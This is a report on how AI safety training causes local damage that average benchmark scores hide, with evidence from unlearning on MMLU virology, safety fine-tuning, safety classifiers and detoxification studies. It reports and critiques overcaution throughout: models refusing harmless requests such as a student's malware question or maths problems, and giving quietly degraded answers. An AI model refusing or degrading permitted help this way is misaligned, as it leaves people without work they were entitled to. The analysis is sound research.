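# Local damage from AI safety training that average scores miss

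## What safety training changes, and what counts as local damage

Developers use safety training to teach a large language model to refuse harmful requests, but it can also make the model less useful for harmless ones. For example, a student defending a computer network in a competition finds malware on a server. She asks a language model how the malware's persistence mechanism works, meaning how it restarts after a reboot, because she needs to know this to remove it permanently. An attacker might type the same words, and the model declines to answer.

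*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives this question as an example of wording that attackers and defenders share. In the paper's records from a real student competition, malware analysis was among the tasks that models refused most often. A developer could easily miss the problem because general benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) contain few questions like hers, if any. A model can therefore fail to help her and keep its aggregate score, the single number averaged over all the items of a benchmark or over all traffic. To see the loss, someone has to score a slice, which is a defined subset of inputs, such as questions about malware, prompts in one dialect, or prompts in a low-resource language (one with little text available for training). Local damage is a loss of ability or help in one slice that is clearly larger than the loss elsewhere.

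### Where safety enters a model

A safety intervention is any step meant to make a model's outputs safer. Developers can intervene at several points between the raw text and the finished product, and the effect on harmless requests depends on which point they choose.

Developers can intervene earliest in the training text, by deleting documents before pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from an enormous corpus. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out knowledge related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter used only a keyword list and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version, for the last phase of training, passed the keyword-flagged documents to a small classifier that let some of them back in. Filters like these catch a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the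 precision of that group's hazardous-biology classifier at 44% when it catches 98% of its targets, so more than half of what it flags is off target. A model that never read the benign documents may not know the answer to a harmless question. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes cutting individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead, because dangerous material often sits in short stretches of otherwise benign documents.

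In supervised fine-tuning, which follows pretraining, developers train the model on requests paired with the answers they want. For safety, many of these pairs are harmful requests with refusals. But a harmful request consists largely of harmless words. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe how training a model to refuse a request for help with a fake testimonial video also ties refusal to "can you help me" and "create a video". They fine-tuned an "uncensored" Llama 3 model on harmful requests with refusals, mixed with about 22,000 ordinary instructions and answers. Its refusal rate rose from 0% to 95.75% on a set of school maths problems, and from 0.8% to 99.1% on a set of database questions. When they replaced the ordinary instructions with 248 harmless ones built from the wording of the harmful requests, the rates fell to 0.99% and 5.4%.

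That is an extreme laboratory case of over-refusal, which means declining an acceptable request. Milder forms appear in ordinary fine-tuning. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracks a small Qwen model during safety fine-tuning and reports that its probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle phases. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models refuse harmless queries even when every safety label in their training data is correct.

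In preference training, and in reinforcement learning more generally, the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones, so much depends on how answers are scored. OpenAI's method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards whatever help the model can give within those limits. This moved the models from flat refusals towards redirections and partial answers without actionable detail. Human and automated judges preferred the result, but someone whose harmless question is close to the limit of what is allowed may now get a less detailed answer with no sign that anything was left out.

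Unlearning is training meant to remove specific hazardous knowledge from a model that already has it. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such method, circuit breaking, as a rival to filtering. It trains the model to keep its internal activity unchanged on benign text while pushing its activity on hazardous text in an unrelated direction, so that the model can no longer process that text properly. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer to a biothreat question, the models trained on filtered text could find the answer there, and the circuit-broken models largely could not. A harmless question that resembles the hazardous set might meet the same interference. (Whether such methods erase the knowledge or only suppress it is a separate dispute.)

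A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that checks requests or outputs while the main model is in use, without changing the main model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one for Claude Fable 5. When the classifier flags a biology request, the system sends the request to a less capable model, a step called fallback. *Redeploying Fable 5* says Anthropic sets its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are probably benign, as a safety margin. According to an Anthropic help page, the checks run on every request to Fable 5 and its successors, 5.1 and 5.2. A user with a harmless biology question can therefore get a weaker answer even though Fable 5 has lost no ability, and a researcher who tested the model without its classifier would miss this problem.

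Real products combine several of these steps, so it is hard to tell which one caused the damage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer filtered the pretraining data, trained one copy of the model for ability and another for safety, and then merged the two by distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of its "teachers". An outside researcher cannot test a version trained without the safety teacher unless the developer builds one.

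### Four outcomes that studies often merge

A refusal like the student's is the easiest outcome to notice. The model declines, whether or not it could have answered. A model that has lost an ability, by contrast, can no longer do the task however the user asks. Other replies fall between refusing and helping. The user may get general advice when she needed steps, or a deflection, which is an off-target or incoherent reply that neither refuses nor helps.

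Safety training can help one group less than another without causing local damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that training cuts unsafe answers from 40% to 10% in English and from 40% to 30% in Thai. Thai speakers are now less protected than English speakers, but this is not local damage because they are still better protected than before. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) measures gains and losses separately. Its Safety Gain is how much lower the rate of unsafe answers is in the aligned model than in a version without safety alignment. Its Safety Cost is how often a judge finds the unaligned version's answer to a harmless prompt more helpful than the aligned model's. The two need to be read together, since a language can have a low Safety Cost simply because the safety training had little effect there.

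Many studies combine some of these outcomes. Campbell and colleagues count flat refusals, refusals with an explanation, and generic guidance in a single refusal rate. Xue and colleagues search for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they miss useless answers that don't contain one. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a stricter measure that gives no credit for "pseudo-compliance", its term for partial or over-cautious answers.

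The choice of measure can change the result. On two of the three sets of harmless prompts that Yoon and colleagues used, refusals accounted for little of the difference between languages in Safety Cost, so a count of refusals would have missed most of it. When both versions of a model answered, the judge's preference depended mostly on how usable and complete the answer was. Users may also fail to notice that an answer is worse, whereas a user who is refused knows to rephrase or look elsewhere.

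### The broad loss: the alignment tax

An older worry is the alignment tax, a broad loss of ability caused by alignment or safety training. Some papers call it the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured it in three reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 safety examples, five times over. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful questions with a short fixed thought and a flat refusal. The other, SafeChain, has answers that include long reasoning about the request. The table gives the percentage accuracy on GPQA, a PhD-level multiple-choice test, with the percentage of answers to dangerous questions that were harmful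 in brackets.

| Model | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59 (60.4) | 35.35 (0.8) | 51.52 (30.8) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.56 (50.7) | 40.40 (6.3) | 54.55 (42.1) |
| LIMO-32B | 49.49 (29.5) | 34.85 (1.2) | 41.41 (30.5) |

DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by about 15 points in two of the models and about 23 in s1.1-32B. s1.1-32B also got worse at mathematics, and its average over three reasoning tests fell from 63.40 to 32.49. A loss that large is visible without splitting the results into subsets. SafeChain reduced accuracy less but also removed far fewer harmful answers, and it lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy by 8 points without making the model any safer.

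Later work has greatly reduced the loss of reasoning accuracy. Xie and colleagues suspected that the harm came from safety examples written in another model's style, so they had the target model reword the examples before fine-tuning and discarded rewordings that rambled or commented on the task. In a 7-billion-parameter model, plain fine-tuning on DirectRefusal had cut average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the reworded examples, accuracy was 48.7%, and the average safety score fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%.

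*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) modifies the training step instead. At each step, it computes the change to the model's weights that would most improve safety and the change that would most improve reasoning. Where the two conflict, it subtracts the conflicting part from the safety change. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on general tests fell from 65.50 to 64.82. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) also projects one change away from another.

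Other recent results are similarly mild. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports that safety tuning changed four small models' scores on four general benchmarks by less than 4 points in either direction and raised their scores on a test of truthfulness by 9 to 14 points. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an average loss of 2 to 4 points from an intervention during pretraining and calls it minimal. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that a loss is unavoidable. That seems right for broad losses in capability.

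Safety training can cause a lot of local damage even when the tax is small, though. Sun and colleagues define the tax as max(0, *J*(before) − *J*(after)), where *J* is a model's expected score over some distribution of harmless reasoning prompts, so its size depends on which prompts are included. The same model whose general average fell by 0.68 went from refusing 4.67% of harmless prompts on three over-refusal tests to refusing 47.67%. Adding harmless prompts to the training lowered that to 22.33%, still nearly five times the starting rate. Within the general average, one of the two coding scores fell by 6 points while other scores rose.

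Kim and Kim make a cleaner comparison by fine-tuning the same Llama model on three versions of the same safety examples, with the refusal sentence alone, the explanation alone, or both. The three models averaged between 53.25 and 54.08 across six general benchmarks. But they properly complied with harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about where to shoot a good photo, at rates from 39% with both parts to 71% with the explanation alone.

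### What a study has to show

A claim of local damage needs three things behind it: a comparison without the intervention, a comparison slice, and harmless test items.

Without a comparison model that lacks the safety intervention, a researcher cannot tell damage from a weakness that was already there. Yoon and colleagues criticize earlier work on safety across languages for this problem, because it typically tested one aligned model and compared its scores between languages. If such a model answers badly in Thai, it may have been weak in Thai before the safety training. The best remedy is to train the model twice, with and without the intervention. O'Brien and colleagues did this from scratch, with and without filtering. Yoon and colleagues did it on a smaller scale, with two fine-tuned models that shared 60,000 training examples. Each model also had 20,000 examples of its own, which were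 safety data for one and ordinary instructions for the other. For their main results, they avoided training pairs of models by editing released ones to remove the internal direction that produces refusals. The edit could disturb other abilities, so they had to check that it did not hurt some languages more than others.

The comparison slice separates local damage from a broad decline. If *S* is the score on the slice in question and *C* the score on the comparison slice, the difference in differences, (*S*after − *S*before) − (*C*after − *C*before), measures local damage. If one dialect falls by 15 points and every other dialect does too, the result is zero, so the decline is broad rather than local.

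The test items need to be harmless because safety training is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. They should also be close enough to harmful requests to trigger the model's safety behaviour, and Yoon and colleagues note that standard benign tasks rarely do this. This is the hardest condition to meet cleanly. The student's question, for example, is harmless because of who she is and what she is doing, but the model receives only her words.

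Most published studies lack at least one of the three. Campbell and colleagues had no version of their models without safety training. Huang and colleagues tested harmless questions before and after safety training, but they were looking for a general loss and did not compare a specific slice with the rest. Kim and Kim compared kinds of safety training with one another, and all of their models had some form of it.

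Not all studies that meet the three conditions find damage. O'Brien and colleagues scored school and college biology separately from 53 other subjects, so damage to harmless biology could have shown up in the scores, and they describe the effects of filtering on general ability as minor. Studies that don't meet all three conditions are still useful. Records like those of Campbell and colleagues establish that people with legitimate work were turned away, but not how often safety training was the cause.

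## How an average hides a loss in one region

### The weighted average

An aggregate score is a weighted average of the scores on its slices. Suppose a test divides into slices that don't overlap. Slice *k* holds a share *w*ₖ of the items, and the model scores *a*ₖ on it. The aggregate score is *A* = Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ. If the model changes and the test stays the same, then

Δ*A* = Σ *w*ₖ Δ*a*ₖ

so each slice's change counts only in proportion to its share of the items. A slice with 1% of the items can fall from a perfect score to zero, and the aggregate drops by one point. If the same slice falls from 80% to 50%, the aggregate drops by 0.3 points. A loss of 0.3 points in every slice would produce exactly the same aggregate.

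### Unlearning and the virology questions

Early work on unlearning provides a well-documented case. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, along with a method for lowering a model's score on the biology and cybersecurity parts. The team called the method CUT in the first release, then replaced it with a simpler version, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning).

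Like circuit breaking, RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on hazardous text and preserves them on benign text. It fine-tunes a few layers using a loss with two terms. The forget term is the squared distance between the activations on hazardous text and a fixed random direction multiplied by a large constant, so minimizing it inflates those activations. The retain term is the squared distance between the new and original activations on benign text. For biology, the hazardous text was research papers from PubMed, and the benign text was Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles.

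Li and colleagues checked for side effects using MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after RMU for three open models of the time. The question counts come from *MMLU*, a documentation page for the evaluation software EvalScope.

| Subject (questions) | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
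|---|---|---|---|
| All of MMLU (14,042) | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| Virology (166) | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security (100) | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College biology (144) | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| College computer science (100) | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

Random guessing scores 25%, so Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B ended up with no measurable knowledge of virology. Their overall scores fell by one and two points, respectively.

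The identity shows where Zephyr-7B's one point went. The model answered 87 virology questions correctly before RMU and 43 afterwards, a loss of 44. One point of the whole test is about 140 questions. Virology therefore has 1.2% of the questions and accounts for about 31% of the drop. Computer security lost another 20 questions, so the two subjects together have 1.9% of the questions and about 46% of the drop. Outside the four subjects in the table, accuracy fell by only about half a point, which makes the difference in differences for virology about −26 points. (This assumes that every question counts equally. If every subject counted equally instead, virology alone would account for almost half a point of the drop.)

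Sampling noise on 166 questions is much too small to explain the virology loss. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), or 3.9 points for the first virology score and 3.4 for the second. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5.2 points, so a 95% interval for the loss runs from roughly 16 to 37 points. The interval for computer security is wider, from about 6 to 34 points. College biology's loss of 4.9 points, with a standard error of 5.6, could easily be chance.

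Overall MMLU would also have been a poor guide for choosing between methods. Three rival methods that Li and colleagues ran on Zephyr-7B cut the overall score to between 40.7% and 51.2%, so RMU looked by far the best at 57.1%. But RMU scored lowest of the four in both virology and computer security. It had also removed the largest amount of hazardous knowledge, which may explain some of the loss.

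Li and colleagues plotted the subject scores and wrote that RMU "unlearns too much". But their main results table shows the overall score and no subject scores.

### Was the loss collateral or intended?

This experiment has a version of each model without the intervention, as well as comparison slices. It is less clear whether the virology questions count as harmless, because virology overlaps with what the method was meant to remove. Li and colleagues classed general biology as knowledge to preserve and expert-level virology as knowledge to remove, and 228 of their 1,273 hazardous biology questions are categorized as "dual-use virology".

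Still, they treated the loss as a fault, because RMU had also removed introductory virology. They attributed the loss to the benign text, which consisted of Wikipedia articles on all sorts of subjects and so couldn't indicate which parts of virology to keep. They had collected harmless biology papers that might have helped, but RMU worked better when the benign text was very different from the hazardous text. With similar text, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to forget.

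A later experiment gives a rough estimate of the overlap. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, recorded the internal state of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model just before it answered each question. They found that 43% of MMLU's virology questions fell inside the region that holds 90% of the hazardous biology questions. This figure measures similarity in the model's internal states, not danger as an expert would judge it, but it allows a rough check on Li and colleagues' result. If RMU had reduced Zephyr-7B to guessing on that 43% and had not affected its answers to the other virology questions, the model would have scored about 41% in virology. It scored 26%, so the damage probably went well beyond the overlap, if the overlap is similar in both models and Zephyr-7B originally did about equally well on both groups of questions.

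Many of the virology questions are also faulty. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked 100 of them by hand in *Are We Done with MMLU?* and found errors in 57, compared with an estimated 6.5% of questions across MMLU. The most common fault was a wrong answer marked as correct, such as sending the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. GPT-4o scored 60% on virology as a whole and 91% on the questions without errors. When the marked answer is wrong, a model that knows the subject loses marks, while a model that guesses still scores about 25%. Faulty questions therefore make the loss look smaller, and Zephyr-7B probably lost more than 26.5 points on the sound ones.

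Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, propose a rule for separating unintended loss from intended loss. A prompt reveals a "knowledge hole" if it is a valid question, the original model answers it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the texts chosen for forgetting do not contain the answer. If those texts define COVID-19, for example, a harmless question about COVID-19 no longer counts as a hole. The rule makes sense for judging whether a method did what its developer specified. But Li and colleagues' forget texts were ordinary research papers with plenty of harmless content, so under this rule, some losses that a nursing student would reasonably call damage would not count. This report instead judges local damage by whether the question itself is harmless.

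How far the damage spreads also depends on the unlearning method. *RippleBench*, a test released in December 2025, has 352,961 questions sorted by how far their topics are from the hazardous biology questions. It reports that after unlearning with ELM, accuracy was lowest near the hazardous topics and recovered smoothly with distance. Two other methods, TAR and GradDiff, caused steep losses at every distance. An average over all the questions would reveal the damage from TAR and GradDiff but could easily miss ELM's, because it is concentrated in a few topics.

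### Pooled scores in recent unlearning work

Two years after Li and colleagues published their subject scores, several unlearning papers still rely on the overall MMLU score. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) uses it to "monitor the side effects of unlearning". *EvoMU* (2026) uses it to measure retained ability after unlearning hazardous biology, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports it alongside accuracy on the hazardous questions.

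A small drop in an average score can hide a large loss in one subject. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its overall MMLU accuracy fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. That 0.85-point drop equals about 119 questions, and MMLU has only 100 on computer security, so the model could have answered all of those incorrectly without a larger drop in its average.

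*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) gives the model written rules about which topics to refuse. With these rules, Qwen3-14B refused at least 94% of the hazardous questions in each field and 3.3% of MMLU questions, which Pan and Wang describe as "minimal over-triggering on benign queries". On the full test, 3.3% would be about 463 questions. Virology, computer security and college biology have 410 in total, so the model could be refusing every question in all three subjects.

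Neither result shows that this happened, and MMLU is a reasonable check for a broad loss of ability. But a loss is most likely in these subjects, and reporting their scores separately takes almost no extra work once the researchers have run the test.

Lee and colleagues did report virology separately. They fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse hazardous biology questions, with harmless questions and answers mixed in. The model then refused 97 of the 166 virology questions. Their own method trains the model to give the hazardous answer when a special marker precedes it and to refuse when the marker is absent. With this method, the model refused 33 of the virology questions.

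### Other ways to miss a loss

In these examples the damaged slice was in the test but had a small weight. A loss can stay hidden for several other reasons.

The slice may be missing from the test, which gives it a weight of zero. Ko and colleagues studied three unlearning methods whose usual check for side effects is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions. Those same questions also served as the benign examples in training, so the check covered precisely the material that the training had protected. To look elsewhere, Ko and colleagues took keywords from the texts chosen for forgetting and had a language model write harmless questions around them. If a harmful text described mixing two chemicals, for example, a new question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. They report that 75.2% of these questions got the lowest possible quality rating from an automated judge, even though the original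 model could answer them. (The paper also gives a figure of 98.7% for questions on more distant topics. Those came from a search that kept only questions with gibberish answers, so the figure is not a failure rate for ordinary questions.)

Gains in other subjects can cancel out a loss in one subject when scores are averaged. After RMU, Mixtral-8x7B answered 26 fewer virology questions correctly but three more in college computer science. A gain of three questions could easily be due to chance, but small gains add up when the rest of the test is large. If Zephyr-7B had improved by a third of a percentage point on the other 13,876 questions, its overall score would have stayed the same despite the collapse in virology.

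Multiple-choice scoring can hide refusals. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and took the most probable letter as its choice, instead of asking it to write an answer. *EvoMU* scores its models in much the same way. One of the letters always has the highest probability, even if the model would have begun its reply with "I'm sorry", so every refusal is counted as a right or wrong answer. The same scoring can hide incoherent replies. LLMU, one of the rival methods that Li and colleagues tested, left Zephyr-7B with 44.7% on MMLU, far above chance, but with the lowest possible score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

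Researchers can also lose sight of refusals by calculating accuracy only on the questions that the model answered. Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment with written answers, which a judge marked as correct, incorrect or refused. Their own figures show how misleading this calculation would be:

| Virology questions, written answers | Original model | After ordinary refusal training |
|---|---|---|
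| Correct, as a share of all questions | 34.3% | 21.7% |
| Refused | 0.0% | 48.2% |
| Correct, as a share of answered questions | 34.3% | 41.9% |

The refusal-trained model gave far fewer correct answers, yet the last row suggests that it improved. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting correct answers and refusals as shares of all questions.

Even the share of all questions answered correctly does not fully capture the effect of refusals. With Lee and colleagues' own method, that share fell only from 34.3% to 29.5%, while refusals rose from zero to 30.1%. Most of the refusals must therefore have replaced answers that would have been wrong. This was a small loss for people who wanted a correct answer, but a larger one for those who wanted an explanation to check against a textbook.

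Finally, a developer may measure blocked requests as a share of all traffic. Harmless virology questions are a tiny part of what people ask a general chatbot. If they are one request in a thousand and a safety classifier blocks half of them, those blocks affect 0.05% of all requests. The biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 could in principle reroute most of a virologist's questions and still affect very little of the total traffic.

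Traffic has a further complication, because its weights change. The identity above holds only while each slice keeps its share. If the shares move as well, the change in the average is

Δ*A* = Σ *w*ₖ(after) Δ*a*ₖ + Σ Δ*w*ₖ *a*ₖ(before)

and the second sum can hide the first. To take invented figures, suppose that security questions are 2% of traffic and get a useful answer 90% of the time, while everything else does so 95% of the time. The average is 94.9%. A new safety intervention cuts the rate for security questions to 30%, and the average falls to 93.7%. The people who ask them then give up and go elsewhere. Once they have all left, the average is 95%, slightly higher than before the intervention.

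### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

A developer can correct most of these problems by scoring the right slice, but only if they know which slice that is. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when nobody has labelled it. The paper uses "hidden stratification" for data with unrecognized subsets that can affect a model's performance, and reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

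One of their examples is a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest x-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Drains were visible in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, and the model had apparently learned to rely on them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. A missed diagnosis is most dangerous for the patients without a drain, because they have not yet had treatment.

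A model for detecting hip fractures had a milder version of the problem. It found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 cases.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list four traits of subsets at risk:

- The subset is rare.
- Its labels are unreliable.
- The features that distinguish it are subtle.
- A misleading feature, such as the chest drain, happens to go along with the right answer in the rest of the data.

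Rarity mainly makes a failure harder to see in the average, and does not alone make a model perform badly. In a set of bone and joint x-rays, images with metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, but the model did best on them, with an AUC of 0.98. It did worst on degenerative joint disease, with an AUC of 0.76, although that was the most common of the three labelled subtypes, at 43%. The signs of that disease are subtle, and the original labels had caught only 60% of the cases.

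They also tried to find the weak subsets automatically, by grouping images that the model represented similarly and comparing the groups' error rates. This worked well for pneumothorax, where drains appeared in 17% of the cases in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. For the bone and joint x-rays, the groups hardly differed in how much hardware or degenerative disease they contained.

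None of these imaging models had undergone safety training, so the study is evidence of uneven performance, not of damage caused by such training. But the kinds of question that safety training seems likely to affect also have the four traits. Virology is a small part of MMLU and has unreliable answer keys. Lee and colleagues point out that harmless and hazardous questions in such a field share vocabulary and concepts, so the difference between them is subtle. When Xue and colleagues' refusal-trained model declined harmless requests, phrases like "can you help me" had become misleading signs of harm, as the chest drain had of a collapsed lung.

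## Before and after training: English dialects and identity terms

Some of the earliest before-and-after comparisons of safety interventions concerned text that names minority groups and text in African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. It allows "We better than before", for example, where standard American English needs "are". (Some of the papers below call it African American Language or African American Vernacular English.)

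### Detoxifying GPT-2

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, gave the first clear demonstration that making a language model safer can damage one slice much more than another. They used GPT-2 medium, a model from 2019 that continues a piece of text and has no training in following instructions or refusing requests. Safety work on such models often meant "detoxification", or getting them to produce fewer slurs, insults and threats. The team tried four methods, all of which relied on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or nontoxic:

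- DAPT (domain-adaptive pretraining) fine-tunes the model on nontoxic comments, in the hope that it forgets how to write toxic ones.
- PPLM (plug and play language models) trains a classifier to recognize toxicity from the model's internal activity. As the model writes, the method repeatedly adjusts that activity to lower the classifier's toxicity score.
- GeDi runs a second, smaller language model alongside the first and combines their probabilities for each next token. A parameter, ω, controls how strongly the second model steers the result.
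- Filtering has the model write ten continuations and returns the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

Only DAPT changes the model's weights. The other three methods damage only GPT-2's output, so a developer could get the original model back by switching them off.

Xu and colleagues first measured the damage by perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts a given text. For a text of *N* tokens,

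perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing blindly among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

The test texts were tweets in African American English, each paired with a version of the same message in what the paper calls White-Aligned English. Another 1,000 tweets contained words for minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim". The team picked out the nontoxic tweets with an automatic toxicity scorer. The study therefore has a model without the intervention, a set of tweets for comparison, and harmless test items.

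Detoxification made even ordinary nontoxic tweets harder to predict, but the effect was larger for tweets in the dialect and tweets with identity terms. With PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on nontoxic White-Aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on tweets that named minorities. An overall figure could easily have hidden this difference. If tweets naming minorities made up 1% of the tokens in a test set and White-Aligned tweets made up the rest, perplexity on the whole set would have risen 2.12-fold, compared with 2.10-fold on the White-Aligned tweets alone.

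The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. With GeDi, that ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers increased ω.

The ratio of 400 is good evidence that strong steering pushed the model away from the dialect, but a poor guide to how much worse a reader would find the output. Perplexity averages logarithms, so a few tokens to which the model assigns almost no probability can dominate the result. In a ten-token tweet, cutting the probability of one token by a factor of a trillion multiplies the perplexity by about 16, even if the other nine are unaffected. At GeDi's default setting, perplexities were nearly infinite, and Xu and colleagues used a setting a hundred times weaker for their main comparison.

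The team gave each model the first half of a tweet, using 50 tweets in each dialect, and had it write 30 more tokens. Three crowdworkers then compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity but usually lowered quality too. More than 80% of the workers found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the topic than the original model's, and every method except DAPT produced less fluent text.

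The ratings were consistently worse for African American English. The gap was largest for relevance, where workers preferred GeDi's continuation only half as often for African American English prompts as for White-Aligned ones. One of GeDi's continuations read "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". Filtering also did worse on the dialect, although it leaves the underlying model and its perplexity unchanged.

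### How biased labels could cause the damage

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the toxicity labels. Their explanation, which draws on earlier studies of toxicity datasets, has four steps:

1. Crowdworkers who label comments are often unfamiliar with African American English and mistake harmless examples for toxic ones.
2. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of those groups often appear in comments that really are toxic.
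3. The labelled data therefore links both the dialect and the names to toxicity, even when the text is harmless.
4. Detoxification passes the link on. DAPT trains the model on text that has lost much of the dialect and many of the names, while the classifiers in the other methods treat both as signs of toxicity and steer the output away from them.

The second step can do damage even when every label is correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of all comments are toxic but 30% of comments containing the word "Muslim" are. A classifier that relies only on this word will raise its estimated odds of toxicity about eightfold when the word appears, although 70% of those comments are harmless. The word is then a misleading sign, like the chest drain in the x-ray study. Xu and colleagues mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

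The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not test it on its own. All four methods used the same labels, and the researchers did not repeat the experiments with corrected ones, so it's unclear how much of the damage better labels would have prevented.

Another confound is that the methods were trained on online comments but tested on tweets, which Xu and colleagues say probably caused part of the loss. Comparing two sets of tweets removes some of the problem, since both differ from comments, but tweets in African American English may differ more. The GeDi result does not rule this out, because raising ω gives more influence to a model fine-tuned on comments. A useful control would be GPT-2 fine-tuned on comments chosen without regard to toxicity.

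Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, largely avoided this confound in one of their tests. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on a large web corpus, then again on versions of the corpus without the documents that a toxicity scorer had flagged. The strictest filter left only 22% of the documents. For nontoxic prompts, training on those documents lowered the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 44% to 17%.

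Welbl and colleagues also tested PPLM and an output filter. They conclude that detoxification disproportionately reduced the model's coverage of text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects, which is consistent with Xu and colleagues' findings. When the scorer gave a detoxified model's output a high toxicity score, human raters often disagreed, so stricter filtering by the same scorer might remove a lot of harmless text.

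This is only partly independent support for the biased-label explanation. The scorer, Perspective API, comes from Jigsaw, which also released the version of Civil Comments that Xu and colleagues used, so the labellers behind both studies could have had similar habits.

### Chat training: unequal gains

Detoxification of this kind predates modern chat models. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) studied the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. They used transcripts of recorded word-guessing games whose players spoke US, Indian or Nigerian English. In the game, one player gives hints about a secret word without using certain forbidden words. The model read a transcript that stopped just before the correct guess and had to supply the secret word. An answer containing a forbidden word counted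 as wrong.

Ryan and colleagues compared public versions of the same models at up to three stages: before chat training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after preference training. Before chat training, accuracy was about 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral, and the dialects differed by about one percentage point. After chat training, the gap was as large as 17.1 points.

Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the accuracy gain in percentage points for two chat models built on Mistral.

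| Fine-tuned model | US English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Preference training then changed little. It raised accuracy in US English significantly in one model, Zephyr, and had no significant effect in another, Starling.

Every dialect improved wherever the change was statistically significant. The difference in differences for Indian English in Mistral SFT is 15.2 − 29.3, or −14.1 points, which looks like serious local damage but was only a smaller gain. (In other languages, too, chat training mostly raised reading-comprehension scores.)

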